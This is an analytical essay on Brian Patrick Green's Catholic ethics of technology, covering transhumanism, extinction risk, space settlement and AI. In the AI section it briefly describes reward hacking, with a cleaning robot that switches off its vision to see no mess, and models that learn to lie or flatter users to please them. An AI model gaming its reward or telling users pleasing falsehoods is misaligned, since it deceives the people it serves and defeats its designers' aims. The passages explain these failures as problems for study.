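# Brian Patrick Green's Catholic ethics of technology, artificial intelligence and existential risk

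## Green's career and his Catholic account of technology

Brian Patrick Green is a Catholic ethicist who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, part of Santa Clara University, a Catholic university in Silicon Valley. He writes about artificial intelligence, space exploration, the re-engineering of the human body and the risk of human extinction. His central claim is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself without gaining the self-control it needs, so its survival now depends on ethics. Green likes technology, and he argues that the Catholic Church has promoted invention for most of its history and that its objections to particular inventions are exceptions.

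### From genetics to the Marshall Islands

Green earned his first degree in genetics at the University of California, Davis, and worked there in molecular biology before deciding that he did not want a career in the laboratory. He had wanted to be a scientist since childhood, and he told Charles Camosy of the Catholic news site Crux in 2019 that he had not known what to do with himself. He joined Jesuit Volunteers International, which sent him to teach high school in the Marshall Islands, a country of low coral atolls in the Pacific. He lived there from summer 2001 to summer 2003.

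The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands after the Second World War, including its first hydrogen bombs. The tests vaporised whole islands, and the fallout caused radiation sickness, cancers and birth defects among the Marshallese. The American military still tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll. In *Risk* (2017), Green recalls watching dummy warheads glow white as they fell through the atmosphere, and having his lessons interrupted by the roar of interceptor rockets. The land averages less than six feet above sea level, and high waves now flood it regularly. Green expects rising water to make many of the islands uninhabitable within decades, and notes that the base is raising its seawall.

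Engineers designed the bombs to destroy, but nobody burned coal in order to flood an atoll, so good intentions do not make a technology safe. Green also drew a lesson from the islands about who suffers from technology, and he likes to quote C. S. Lewis's claim in *The Abolition of Man* that man's power over nature is a power that some men exercise over others. He told Camosy that all this sank in slowly and that he understood its meaning only during his doctoral studies at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, where he earned master's and doctoral degrees in ethics and social theory.

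Green applied to perhaps fifty places, and only Santa Clara's School of Engineering wanted a technology specialist, according to an interview in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethical Issues in AI and the Role of the Vatican*. Religion and theology departments were not interested in one. He began teaching at the School of Engineering in 2011, joined the Markkula Center in 2013 and has held his present post since January 2018. He describes himself as an ethicist only partly trained in theology, and most of his students have been engineers.

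### The Catholic ideas he starts from

Catholic social teaching is the Church's body of teaching on society, economy and politics. It is usually dated from 1891, when Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) that defended a living wage and workers' right to form unions. Millennial's *How to Understand Pope Francis’ Critique of Technocratic Thinking* (2023) describes the popes since then as judging technology by what it does to persons and communities, above all the most vulnerable. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, at which Green spoke, noted that the present pope, Leo XIV, signed his encyclical on artificial intelligence on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

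That test rests on the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image, from which Catholics derive human dignity. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a document by theologians who work under the Vatican's doctrine office, describes this dignity as infinite and as a gift that nobody constructs or acquires. If so, neither improvements to a person's body or mind nor disabilities could change how much dignity that person has.

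Green also relies on the ideas of prudence and the technocratic paradigm. Prudence, in Aristotle and in Catholic ethics, is the skill of judging rightly what to do in a particular case, and people gain it by experience. The technocratic paradigm is Pope Francis's name for a habit of treating people and nature as material to control and use efficiently. Green stresses one part of it, the belief that every problem is a problem of efficiency, so technology can solve it without ethics. He warns readers of Francis's 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'* not to confuse this paradigm with technological progress, which Francis praises at length.

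### Mills and crossbows

In *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, Green (2017) begins with Aristotle's division of reason into theory, practice and production. He argues that Christian thinkers adopted the first two but gave production little attention. Thomas Aquinas devoted only two of the thousands of articles in his *Summa Theologiae* to the virtue of "art", the skill of making things. Monks and builders still made things, so Green looks for the Church's attitude to technology in what Catholics did, and reads the modern documents in light of that history.

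The earliest known tide-powered mill belonged to the monks of Nendrum, on Strangford Lough in Ireland, and dates from between the early seventh and late eighth centuries. Carthusians drilled Europe's first artesian well in 1126. The Brothers of the Bridge, a French religious order of the same century, built the bridge at Avignon with flattened arches and piers shaped to stop the river scouring them away. Later, churches and monasteries adopted so many mechanical clocks that a clockmaking industry developed. Christians in the Greek East, however, thought that keeping time profaned a holy place. In the 1120s, the theologian Hugh of St. Victor gave the mechanical arts a role in salvation.

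The Church has also opposed some inventions. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade Christians to shoot one another with crossbows. Green concedes that the ban failed, but argues that it left behind the idea that some weapons are immoral in themselves. He finds the same idea in the Strasbourg Agreement of 1675 against poison weapons and in the twentieth-century conventions on chemical and biological arms. The Vatican condemned the atomic bomb the day after Hiroshima. It has also condemned contraception, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), surrogacy and several other reproductive technologies.

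Green thinks a single rule covers all these cases. A technology is a means to an end, so its moral character depends on the actions it makes easier. Aquinas held that the first principle of practical reason is to do good and avoid evil. People should therefore pursue technologies that make good actions easier and avoid those that make bad ones easier, and institutions should govern the many that can do either. In practice the Church promotes technologies that serve life and tries to limit those that harm it.

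*On Scientific Progress and Human Development*, a commentary on extracts from official Church teaching, also finds a positive view of progress there, provided that progress serves the whole person. Some of Green's historical evidence is weaker. He lists Catholic scientists such as Ampère and Pasteur, but a scientist's faith does not show that the Church promoted his work. The crossbow ban of 1139 is a precedent for trying to restrain a weapon, but it had little success, and Green asserts its link to modern treaties without tracing it.

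A bigger problem with the rule is that it decides very little until someone says which actions are good. Green writes that the Church is "anti-bad-technology", but the Amish, whom he places at the sceptical end of the Christian spectrum, could say the same of themselves. He grants that what counts as bad is "a separate debate", but most of the Church's critics are having that debate. For example, the Church's early adoption of clocks will not change the mind of someone who thinks that IVF helps a couple do something good.

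His scheme also leaves room for neutral technologies, but Francis wrote, in a passage Green quotes, that science and technology are not neutral. Leo XIV (2026) goes further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that technology is "never neutral" because it takes on the character of the people who design it, pay for it, regulate it and use it. Green classifies technologies by what people can do with them, while Leo also considers who made them and on what terms. Green could probably accept this addition, since he often returns to Lewis on power, but it would leave few technologies in his neutral category.

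Green explains why a Church with this record now looks hostile to technology by saying that powerful people have more wrong choices open to them. He remarks that heads of state need to be counseled against war, while a baby does not. He told The Atlantic that the Church risks being left behind unless it recovers its own optimistic history (excerpted in Santa Clara University's *The Vatican Is Wooing Silicon Valley*, 2018).

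### The duty to prevent self-destruction

Green thinks the same growth in power gives the Church an urgent task. In *Laudato Si'*, Francis repeats Benedict XVI's statement in the 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Green takes "above all" literally and concludes that Catholics have a duty to work against existential risks, meaning risks that threaten human extinction. He names climate change, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

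That list goes beyond the quoted line, which Francis joins to the duty to care for nature. The extension is still fair, since elsewhere in the encyclical Francis counts nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology among the sources of a power that nothing ensures people will use wisely. Francis thinks humanity lacks a sound ethics and culture capable of setting limits. Green accordingly puts moral improvement ahead of technical improvement, though he does not think good people can manage with poor tools. He writes that a "truly prudent" person would use the best means available, including ones not yet invented, to maximise the good they do. This view of prudence puts rather a lot of weight on efficiency for an opponent of the technocratic paradigm, but it differs from that paradigm because ethics chooses the end before anyone starts to maximise.

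Green proposes that Catholics help to reduce catastrophic risks, encourage the settlement of space, and limit the bad effects of transhumanism. He includes transhumanism because humanity could also perish "by transformation into something no longer human".

### Transhumanism, imagined and real

Transhumanists want to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, particularly ageing and death. Green spoke at a transhumanist conference in 2014, in a talk published as *Roman Catholicism and Transhumanism*, and made the same case in a journal article, *Transhumanism and Roman Catholicism* (2015). At an earlier meeting, he had heard speakers assert that Christians would oppose longer life because it competes with heaven, and that they would never let people with extended lives die. He thought both claims were false, and sorted the supposed conflicts between Catholicism and transhumanism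 into four myths and four real tensions.

Green rejects the myth that the Catholic Church works against life extension in practice, pointing out that it runs hospitals. By a Vatican body's count, the Church runs 26% of the world's health-care facilities, though Green admits this figure may be biased. He also rejects the myth that the Church opposes longer life in principle. Catholics believe that losing heaven is worse than dying, but a person can live long and still reach heaven. Catholic hospitals are also not required to keep everyone alive. Moral theologians long ago asked whether a patient sinned by refusing a doctor's advice to move to a warmer climate, and answered that nobody has to accept a treatment that is too burdensome.

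The remaining myth concerns genetic modification. In 1930 Pius XI wrote that people could accept certain aims of the eugenics movement if the methods were upright. The methods of the day, such as forced sterilisation, did not meet that condition. Green admits that the wording leaves unclear whether the pope was endorsing those aims or merely describing them, but he infers that the Church objects to the methods, so better methods would reopen the question. On this basis he calls gene therapy "completely unproblematic" and enhancement "still debatable", though the Church is very wary of enhancement. Heritable changes are harder to defend. A 2008 Vatican document found no existing form of heritable gene therapy acceptable, and Green expects approval only once the techniques work well.

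The Church's present stance roughly fits this division. According to the National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains*, the Church supports promising gene-editing therapies for sickle cell anaemia and beta-thalassemia, and rejects projects that create embryos by IVF and screen them for desirable traits. In his 2017 article, Green likewise considers longer-lasting health and greater knowledge good aims, but he thinks enhancement goes wrong when it takes God's place or uses some people as instruments for others.

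The plainest tension Green considers real is that physical immortality is very unlikely. People have long peddled it, and nobody has delivered. Another tension concerns justice, because money spent on radical life extension could save people who die today of preventable causes, though Green concedes that the same objection applies to nearly all research. Rich people who never died might also keep compounding their wealth forever.

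A third tension concerns the concept of omnipotence, which some transhumanists say they seek. In classical theology, God exists of himself, outside time, and is already everything he could be. He therefore does not acquire power, and nothing that starts out limited can become what he is. Green offers the word "anthropotence" for the power humans do have, measured as a share of what all humans can do together. By this measure, the average person in 2014 scored one seven-billionth.

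The last tension concerns utopia. Anyone who assigns infinite value to a future state can justify any finite evil that brings it nearer. Green sees that heaven raises the same difficulty for Christians, and answers that St. Paul forbids doing evil so that good may come of it. Later in the same talk, he suggests that if a harm such as extinction is infinite, any probability above zero is too high. Without the same fixed limit on permissible means, that reasoning could justify terrible measures to prevent extinction.

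### Objections from both sides

A listener at the talk said that the Church would "freak out" at a 300-year-old, because such a life is unnatural. Green replied that Catholic moralists have argued for a thousand years over whether human nature lies in the body or in reason. If it lies in reason, using reason to live longer is what humans ought to do. He thought most Catholic theologians would reject the charge of unnaturalness. The objection is therefore not decisive, but Green's reply does not settle how much change a human being may undergo. In an interview for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 12* (2023), he answered, in his words "somewhat unsatisfyingly", that this depends on one's theory of human nature.

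By then he had become more critical of transhumanism. In 2014 he had called the Church and transhumanism close allies on life extension and described the real tensions between them as serious but not fatal. He answered "No" to transhumanism in the title of his chapter in a 2022 book. He told Patheos that the movement treats human nature as defective yet trusts the same humans to design something better, and that he had heard some transhumanists defend government-enforced eugenics.

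Green's earlier warmth toward transhumanism had misled at least one critic. Ham (2016), in *Spirituality in Christian Transhumanism*, counted him among three "Christian transhumanist theologians" who wanted Christians to accept the movement, and worried about an erosion of trust. Green (2022), in *Green Responds to Ham on Christianity and Transhumanism*, answered that she had misunderstood him. His reply is more convincing, since half of the 2015 article is about what divides Christianity from transhumanism.

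Transhumanists can object that Green's "no" applies to only some of them. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, replying to a different Christian critic, Cannon (2026) defined transhumanism as the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities, and called the view of it as an escape from creaturely dependence common but reductive. By that definition, much of what Green approves would count as transhumanist. He would disagree with those who regard human nature as something to get past, and he does usually write "some transhumanists".

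The International Theological Commission criticizes the wish for immortality within this world, calling the quest for it a presumption "both naive and arrogant". In 2014, Green treated the wish to avoid facing death as an attitude that some transhumanists might have and others might not, and he gave more attention to how likely immortality was. Asked about immortality after the talk, he said that humans are "much more likely to drive ourselves extinct than we are to become immortal".

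## Why Green puts human survival first, and how he would reduce the risk of extinction

Green's belief that humanity is likelier to destroy itself than to become immortal comes from an argument about power. In *Risk*, he says he repeats one version in every engineering ethics course he teaches, which is that weakness used to constrain humankind and now good judgment has to. *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2018) gives a longer version, roughly as follows.

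1. For most of history people were too weak to do harm on the largest scale, and their weakness made many of their choices for them.
2. Technology has removed that limit.
3. Only ethics can replace it, so people must now hold themselves back on purpose.
4. If they do not learn to, they may soon face a catastrophe larger than any before.
5. Ethics exists only where there are beings capable of it.
6. Human survival is therefore the paramount goal of ethics.

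Green illustrates the old limit with a Roman emperor, who had to march or sail his troops to the enemy. However mad the emperor was, he could not incinerate his enemies in minutes, as a state with nuclear missiles can. The last two steps draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the only truly categorical imperative, one that binds people whatever they want, is that humans should exist. Green shortens this to "No human; no ethics." Earlier moralists could take this imperative for granted because nobody could choose extinction.

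Nuclear weapons could certainly cause devastation, but it is less certain that they could cause human extinction. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) writes that radiation from the roughly 17,000 weapons then existing would not kill everyone, but that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve millions or even billions of people, with extinction as the worst case. The difference matters because Green separates existential risks from global catastrophic risks, which threaten to devastate large areas of the Earth, and "No human; no ethics" applies only to extinction.

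Ethics is also probably not the only thing that can replace weakness as a restraint. Locks, treaties, fear of retaliation and the difficulty of making weapons-grade uranium all restrain people too. Green can answer that somebody has to choose to set up such restraints, and he told Santa Clara Magazine's *Space* that doing the right thing requires a world that rewards good behaviour. But rewards and locks work even on people who are morally no better than their ancestors, so Green's call in *Risk* for a change of heart asks for more than his argument needs.

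### Whether survival can be the highest goal

The claim that ethics needs humans does not by itself establish that survival is the "paramount goal" of ethics. A hospital needs electricity, and in a blackout restoring the power comes first, but supplying power is not the hospital's purpose. Survival could likewise be the most urgent task for ethics without being its highest aim. The title of Green's 2019 paper on space calls self-preservation humankind's "first ethical priority", which fits this milder reading, while "paramount goal" does not.

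Catholic ethics forbids some acts, such as deliberately killing an innocent person, even when they would save many lives. If survival always came first, those prohibitions would have to give way once enough was at stake. Green's best reply is a point he made about utopia in 2014, that St. Paul forbids doing evil for the sake of good. Michael Baggot, a Catholic bioethicist, made a related point alongside Green in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, that Leo warns in his encyclical against sacrificing actual people to a vision of humanity's future. Baggot was thinking of discarded embryos, but the warning would apply equally to a ruthless programme for survival. With this limit, Green's conclusion is that preventing extinction comes first among morally permissible acts, which is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2018 and easier to defend.

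Green's wording raises another difficulty. He writes that ethics needs humans, "or at least some material, free, and rational creatures". If such creatures live elsewhere, or evolve after us, ethics can outlast humanity. A Catholic has further reasons to want humans in particular to survive, starting with the doctrine that God made them in his image, but the argument would then rest on that doctrine rather than on the claim that ethics needs humans.

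Green also uses the argument against people he calls eco-nihilists, who think humanity so destructive that it deserves to die out. In his textbook *Space Ethics*, he says they contradict themselves by making an ethical case for removing ethics from the universe. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, answers with a story. An explorer named Bea is stranded on a planet whose gentle, intelligent, lobster-like inhabitants have no concept of obligation. She discovers that her brain waves are killing them and most other life there. Bea is the only moral agent on the planet, and she cannot find out whether any humans survive elsewhere. She stops eating and dies so that the others can live.

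Stoner is right that someone can value things other than ethics and give up the last moral agent for their sake, so Green's charge of incoherence fails. Bea's choice may be right or wrong, but it is no more incoherent than a soldier's choice to fall on a grenade to save friends.

Stoner then argues that humanity is in Bea's position and should prefer to die out soon, by having no more children. This is much less convincing. Stoner says that if Bea could learn to live harmlessly, her duty would be either to change or to die, and Green's whole programme is an attempt to change. Stoner doubts that humans will manage it, citing the large animals that disappeared wherever people arrived. But humans have only recently begun to try, so their poor record is a weak reason to give up on them.

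### Counting extinction as an infinite loss

Green (2016) presented *Emerging Technologies, Catastrophic Risk, and Ethics* to engineers at a conference of the IEEE, their largest professional body. He argued that many new technologies promise great but finite benefits while risking extinction, which he counted as "an infinite loss". He concluded that people should develop these technologies with great care.

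His premise implies that care is not enough. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing extinction, a loss of size L. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pL. If L is infinite, the result is minus infinity for any p above zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then outweighs a cure for every disease, and nobody should build the technology.

Refraining can also be dangerous. Baum's example is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying particles high in the atmosphere to block sunlight. The particles fall out within about five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise quickly just as the survivors were least able to cope, and Baum thinks this double catastrophe could end in extinction. Without geoengineering, however, warming might at times make much of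 the land too hot and humid for people to survive without air conditioning. If each choice has some chance of ending in extinction, both have an expected value of minus infinity, and the rule cannot rank them.

The table uses invented probabilities. It compares an infinite loss with a loss of 10 billion lives, slightly more than the number of people now alive, and with a loss of 10^16 lives. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) cites the last figure from earlier work as a low estimate of how many people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth.

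| Choice | Chance of extinction | Expected loss if L is infinite | If L is 10 billion lives | If L is 10^16 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 in a billion | infinite | 10 lives | 10 million lives |
| Refrain | 1 in a million | infinite | 10,000 lives | 10 billion lives |

Building is the safer choice with either finite loss. But suppose that refraining carried no risk and that the technology would save a thousand lives. Building would then be right if extinction meant the loss of 10 billion lives and wrong if it meant the loss of 10^16, so the answer depends heavily on how one counts people who do not yet exist. Nobody knows the probabilities this precisely for real technologies. Cremer and Kemp think that expected-value reasoning is hard to justify when so much is uncertain, and warn that people who study extinction can recommend responses that do more harm than good.

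Green could stop treating extinction as an infinite loss and still put survival first. He could choose whatever carries the lowest chance of extinction and use other benefits only to break ties. This rule would make it possible to rank building a technology against not building it, but it would also require giving up a cure for cancer to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss fits his advice better, since it explains why engineers should take great care and still allows them to build things.

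Green's definition of existential risk is easier to defend than his arithmetic. Cremer and Kemp object to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe. Green counts only extinction, so people who disagree about the ideal future can still use his definition. They would still disagree about his worry that humanity could perish by becoming something no longer human, because Bostrom thinks that never being able to make such a change might itself be a catastrophe.

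### Confining, steering and preparing

The 2016 paper proposes three strategies. Two are forms of mitigation, which makes a disaster less likely or smaller. One is to keep research on risky technologies among professional scientists and engineers, and the other is to direct development toward good uses. The third strategy is adaptation, preparing to respond to a disaster and recover from it. Green wants professional societies to play key roles in all three.

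Confinement works best when a technology needs rare materials or huge factories, and works badly for AI models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, and the French company Mistral has released those of several of its own. Once people have copied the weights, no professional society can recall them. Professionals, not amateurs, built these models, and their employers chose to publish them. Confinement therefore depends on professionals and their employers having good judgment, which Green says is in short supply.

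Biology has a similar problem. Green titled his paper on synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered organisms, *Little Prevention, Less Cure*. The title reasonably describes the danger from an engineered disease, which can copy itself and spread before anyone has a treatment. In *Risk*, Green lists the democratization of biotechnology, bioterrorism and biodefence among the subjects he teaches engineers. As the tools spread more widely, confinement becomes less effective and safety depends more on defence.

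Technology is hard to steer toward good uses because one machine can often serve opposite ends. Green describes submarine drones that find and kill the starfish damaging Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and notes that people could reprogram them to hunt other creatures, even humans. A developer can choose the first use of such a drone but has much less control over later uses.

Preparation avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to predict or control what other people will do, but it can be very expensive. Engineers have studied damming the Golden Gate to keep the rising sea out of San Francisco Bay, which Green says would cost tens of billions of dollars. Recovery requires survivors, which is one reason he wants some people to live elsewhere.

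### A second home for humanity

Green made his case in a 2019 paper in the journal *Futures*, *Self-Preservation Should Be Humankind's First Ethical Priority and Therefore Rapid Space Settlement Is Necessary*. According to a Reason magazine summary reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy*, he argues that there is no morality without human beings, so avoiding extinction is the most fundamental obligation. He concludes that settling other worlds is morally necessary because it makes extinction less likely. Green sounded less certain in the Center's *Ethics in Space* (2021), where he listed preserving the species as one argument for going into space and then asked whether going was worth it.

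A self-sufficient settlement on the Moon or Mars could survive an asteroid strike on Earth, a supervolcano or a nuclear winter, as well as a pandemic if nobody brought the disease with them. It would offer much less protection against a war that spread into space, or against a hostile AI, because the AI could reach it by radio and its inhabitants would depend on computers for their air.

Self-sufficiency is also a very hard condition to meet. Green told Santa Clara Magazine that the Moon could serve as a "back-up Earth" at much less cost and risk than Mars, and that settlers could import what it lacked from Earth or from asteroids. But a settlement that needed supplies from Earth would not survive long without them. Asteroid mining might eventually replace those supplies, but until then the Moon base would be a backup only for disasters from which Earth recovered fairly soon.

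Green's preference for the Moon, which has no life to contaminate, resolves a tension between settling quickly and settling responsibly. People on Mars would bring microbes that could contaminate any life there, so he wants scientists to study the planet first, and he expects good science to take longer than Elon Musk would like.

Green supports space settlement for the sake of human survival, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes it for the same reason. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that expansion into the solar system would probably lead to extinction. He says that weapons in space would make nuclear war more likely, that a state able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also aim one at it, and that a colony on Mars might one day fight Earth. He wants people to put off ambitious settlement for at least several centuries. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*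 (Milligan, 2024) reviews his book together with *Space Ethics*.

Milligan replies that the technology for throwing an asteroid would also help people stop one, so the danger might be greatest for a limited period. He also doubts that anyone can so confidently predict the outcome of such a complicated process, or that governments could realistically give up their ambitions. *Space Ethics* treats asteroid weapons as a new example of the familiar problem that peaceful tools can also serve in war. Milligan describes it as a textbook that surveys the issues rather than arguing for one overall position, so it does not try to answer Deudney fully.

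Deudney could accept everything Green says about the duty to survive and still reject his conclusion. They disagree about whether space settlement would remove more risk than it creates, and nobody has good figures for that. The infinite-loss rule does not resolve the disagreement, because settling space and staying on Earth both carry some chance of extinction.

### AI as a powerful means

In 2018, Green called AI an existential risk because of what people might do with it. He described it as a smart means that makes its users more effective at good or evil, and wrote that it would do harm "at the bidding of its human masters". He therefore most wanted people to become better at controlling themselves before they became more effective at "stupidity and evil". In *Risk*, he had dismissed as mythology the hope that an explosion of machine intelligence would save everyone.

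AI can also increase existing dangers. In AI and Faith's *Brian Green / Vatican Conference on AI and the Common Good*, Green named existential risk as his main medium-term worry. Joining AI to nuclear weapons would take the choice to end civilisation away from humans, and people would learn better ways to kill by applying AI to synthetic biology.

The 2018 article also describes machines that go wrong even when no user intends harm. Green quotes a list of technical safety problems that includes reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. He also mentions value alignment, the problem of making an AI act as humans wish. He points out that an AI trained to explain itself might give answers people like instead of accurate ones, and so "learn to lie in order to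 satisfy us".

He places these points under the headings of function, transparency and the automation of ethics, and leaves them out of his account of existential danger. He says fears of a robot rebellion assume either widespread hacking or machines with something like consciousness and volition, which may be impossible. But the cleaning robot can go wrong without either if its training rewards the wrong thing.

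Researchers have since found something close to his lying machine. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Models trained this way can become sycophantic, producing the answers users want to hear even when those answers are false.

Flattery is far less serious than catastrophe, but it bears out Green's 2018 warning about pleasing answers. It fits less well with his picture of AI as a tool that does what its master wants, because nobody asked these models to flatter anyone. Green could correctly reply that people designed the training, so people are still at fault. But a conscientious engineer could make the same mistake, and better character alone would not reveal it, so somebody also has to test the model.

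Green's approach does include technical work. In *Brian Green*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, he describes AI as able to act autonomously in increasingly general ways and lists four paths in his own work on AI existential safety. Two are direct work on AI risks and solutions, and training present and future AI practitioners, and those who teach them, to use practical ethical tools. The other two are work on refuges, both on and off the Earth, and work with cultural institutions, such as the Vatican, that need to know more about AI. The refuges would do little against a hostile AI, for the reasons given above, but they could help people survive a war or an engineered disease that AI had made worse.

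By 2026 he was also stressing how strange language models are. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar he said that they learn from human data and then operate in a way that is "very alien". He noted that some people call AI the "final exam", and agreed that humanity, which has dabbled in ethics throughout its history, now has to get ethics right or destroy itself.

Green wrote in 2018 that each generation must learn self-control again and that nobody will ever solve the problem for good. His account is more accurate than the phrase, which conveys urgency but suggests a test that people take only once. Even a small danger adds up if it never goes away. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every year would leave humanity only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

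## What Green says AI does to human judgment and agency

If each generation has to learn self-control again, it needs chances to practise, and Green thinks AI could take many of them away. In the 2018 article where he makes his argument about extinction, Green asks twelve questions about AI. Some are about the machine, such as whether it works safely and whether anyone can understand it, and others are about society, such as who will lose work and who will get the money. He also asks what will happen to people's moral skill, how they should treat machines that seem conscious, and what human life will mean if machines surpass human intelligence. He gives each question only a page or two and offers the list as the start of a conversation.

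### Judgment without practice

Green worries that AI could weaken people's prudence, which they gain by experience. Aristotle noticed that children lack it, and Green adds that even kind and well-behaved children do not yet know enough. He writes that AI systems may be like children to us now but could soon be more like parents who make our choices for us. Adults with good judgment would then lose it through disuse, and young people would never acquire it. This is moral deskilling, an idea Green credits to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote about it in 2015 and 2016.

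Engineers who work on value alignment hope to build machines that choose well. Green thinks they have paid too little attention to the side effect of making people morally weaker. Success could make this worse, since people have less reason to think for themselves when the machine is usually right.

*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green 2025) describes a Louisiana program that shows how this might happen. Its designers meant it to suggest help that would prepare prisoners for release. The state instead uses its risk scores to rule prisoners out for parole, and a nearly blind 70-year-old man lost his chance because the software rated him a moderate risk. Parole board members have to judge whether remorse is genuine, whether a sick old man is still dangerous, and when to take a chance on a person. If a score decides the case before any hearing, neither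 experienced nor new members get practice at making those judgments. If the state later stopped using the software, the board might have nobody left who could make them well.

The example also shows a gap in Green's argument. Practice improves judgment only when people find out how their decisions turned out, and a board that refuses parole never learns whether the prisoner would have behaved well. Some of the judgment that machines replace may therefore not have been very good.

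Green suggests keeping AI out of certain kinds of moral decisions. He also suggests using it to teach, by placing learners in hundreds of historical and fictional cases in virtual reality. These simulations could supply the missing feedback, though somebody would have to decide which choices were right. Green is doubtful, because people are already bad at moral education and adding AI may not make them better at it.

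In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors lost skill after they began using AI. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, and compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its arrival. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

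The result supports Green's premise that people get worse at what machines help them do, but spotting a growth is a technical skill, so the result does not show that fairness or compassion fades in the same way. People practise those at home as well as at work. If moral deskilling happens, it will probably appear first in specialised decisions that people make only on the job, such as granting parole.

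### Forgeries and rubies

Green is sure that developers will build machines that seem conscious. He sees no reason to think that a close imitation of consciousness would be the real thing, any more than forged money is real money or an actor is the famous person he plays. But he also notes that a synthetic ruby really is a ruby, because it has the same chemical makeup as a natural one. On whether someone could duplicate consciousness that exactly, he writes, "I doubt it, but I cannot be certain."

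The comparisons give him little reason to lean either way. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of who printed it, while a ruby is a ruby because of what it is made of. A computer that imitates adding two numbers has added them, whatever it is made of. Nobody can tell which of these cases consciousness resembles without knowing what makes a being conscious, which is still unknown.

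Green also treats "artificial general intelligence" as another name for artificial consciousness. Most developers use the term for a machine that can match people across a wide range of tasks, whether or not it is conscious.

Green advises people to treat human-like machines decently, whether or not the machines can feel. Someone who treats such a machine cruelly practises cruelty, and in virtue ethics what people practise becomes their character. Kant made a similar argument about animals.

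Green overstates the case when he says we know this harm occurs. Actors play murderers and millions of people shoot human-like figures in video games, and most do not seem to become cruel. Knowing that it is pretence may protect them. Somebody who screams at a household robot every evening is not pretending, so Green's worry is more plausible there. His argument would still be incomplete if the machine were conscious, because the worst thing about torturing it would be its suffering.

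### Love above intelligence

Green says that the capacity to love and be loved matters more than the capacity to think. He is responding to the worry that if intelligence makes humans special, as many philosophers have thought, machines that outdo us might make us second-class beings beside our own creations. He wonders whether handing intelligence over to machines might help people see that love matters more.

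In 2018 he drew an economic proposal from it, suggesting that the wealth from AI could properly pay parents at home, people who look after the elderly and those who run soup kitchens, all of whom earn little or nothing for this work. He also imagined a "universal payment-for-others", money that people could use only to pay for other people's work or reward their good deeds.

He gave the same answer in an April 2026 interview with Straus (2026), *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* He said that an AI model of someone's parents does not replace them and that "AI cannot love for you." He also borrowed Vallor's image of AI as a mirror, which implies that a person who falls in love with an AI is in love with a reflection.

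This answer depends on his view of consciousness. If a machine could be truly conscious, as a synthetic ruby is truly a ruby, it might also be able to love, and love would no longer set humans apart either. The capacity to love also cannot be what gives each person worth, because a newborn baby or someone in a coma may not be able to exercise it. Catholics can appeal instead to the doctrine that God gives everyone equal dignity. Green's answer works better as an account of what people should live for than of what gives them worth.

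### The AI Research Group and the idea of encounter

Since 2020, Green has worked on these questions with the AI Research Group, a group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists convened by the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. According to Straus, Pope Francis began raising AI with Vatican officials around 2018 and asked Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop, to find out who was building and studying it. Tighe visited the University of Notre Dame and Santa Clara, which later helped choose the group's members. The pandemic stopped them from meeting in March 2020, so they worked online until they met at Santa Clara in September 2022.

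Their first book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, appeared online in December 2023 and in print in 2024. Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales were the lead authors. Green was one of sixteen contributing authors, so the book's arguments are the group's, not his alone.

The title refers to Francis's call for a "culture of encounter", in which people meet one another "mind with mind and heart with heart". The group contrasts this culture with the technocratic paradigm. On a 2026 podcast from the magazine Comment, Green illustrated the contrast with someone who looks at a forest and sees only board feet of lumber. He found the same habit on both sides of the immigration debate. In his account, some people want immigrants to pick crops, others want a certain number of millions gone, and neither side is thinking about particular people with families and histories.

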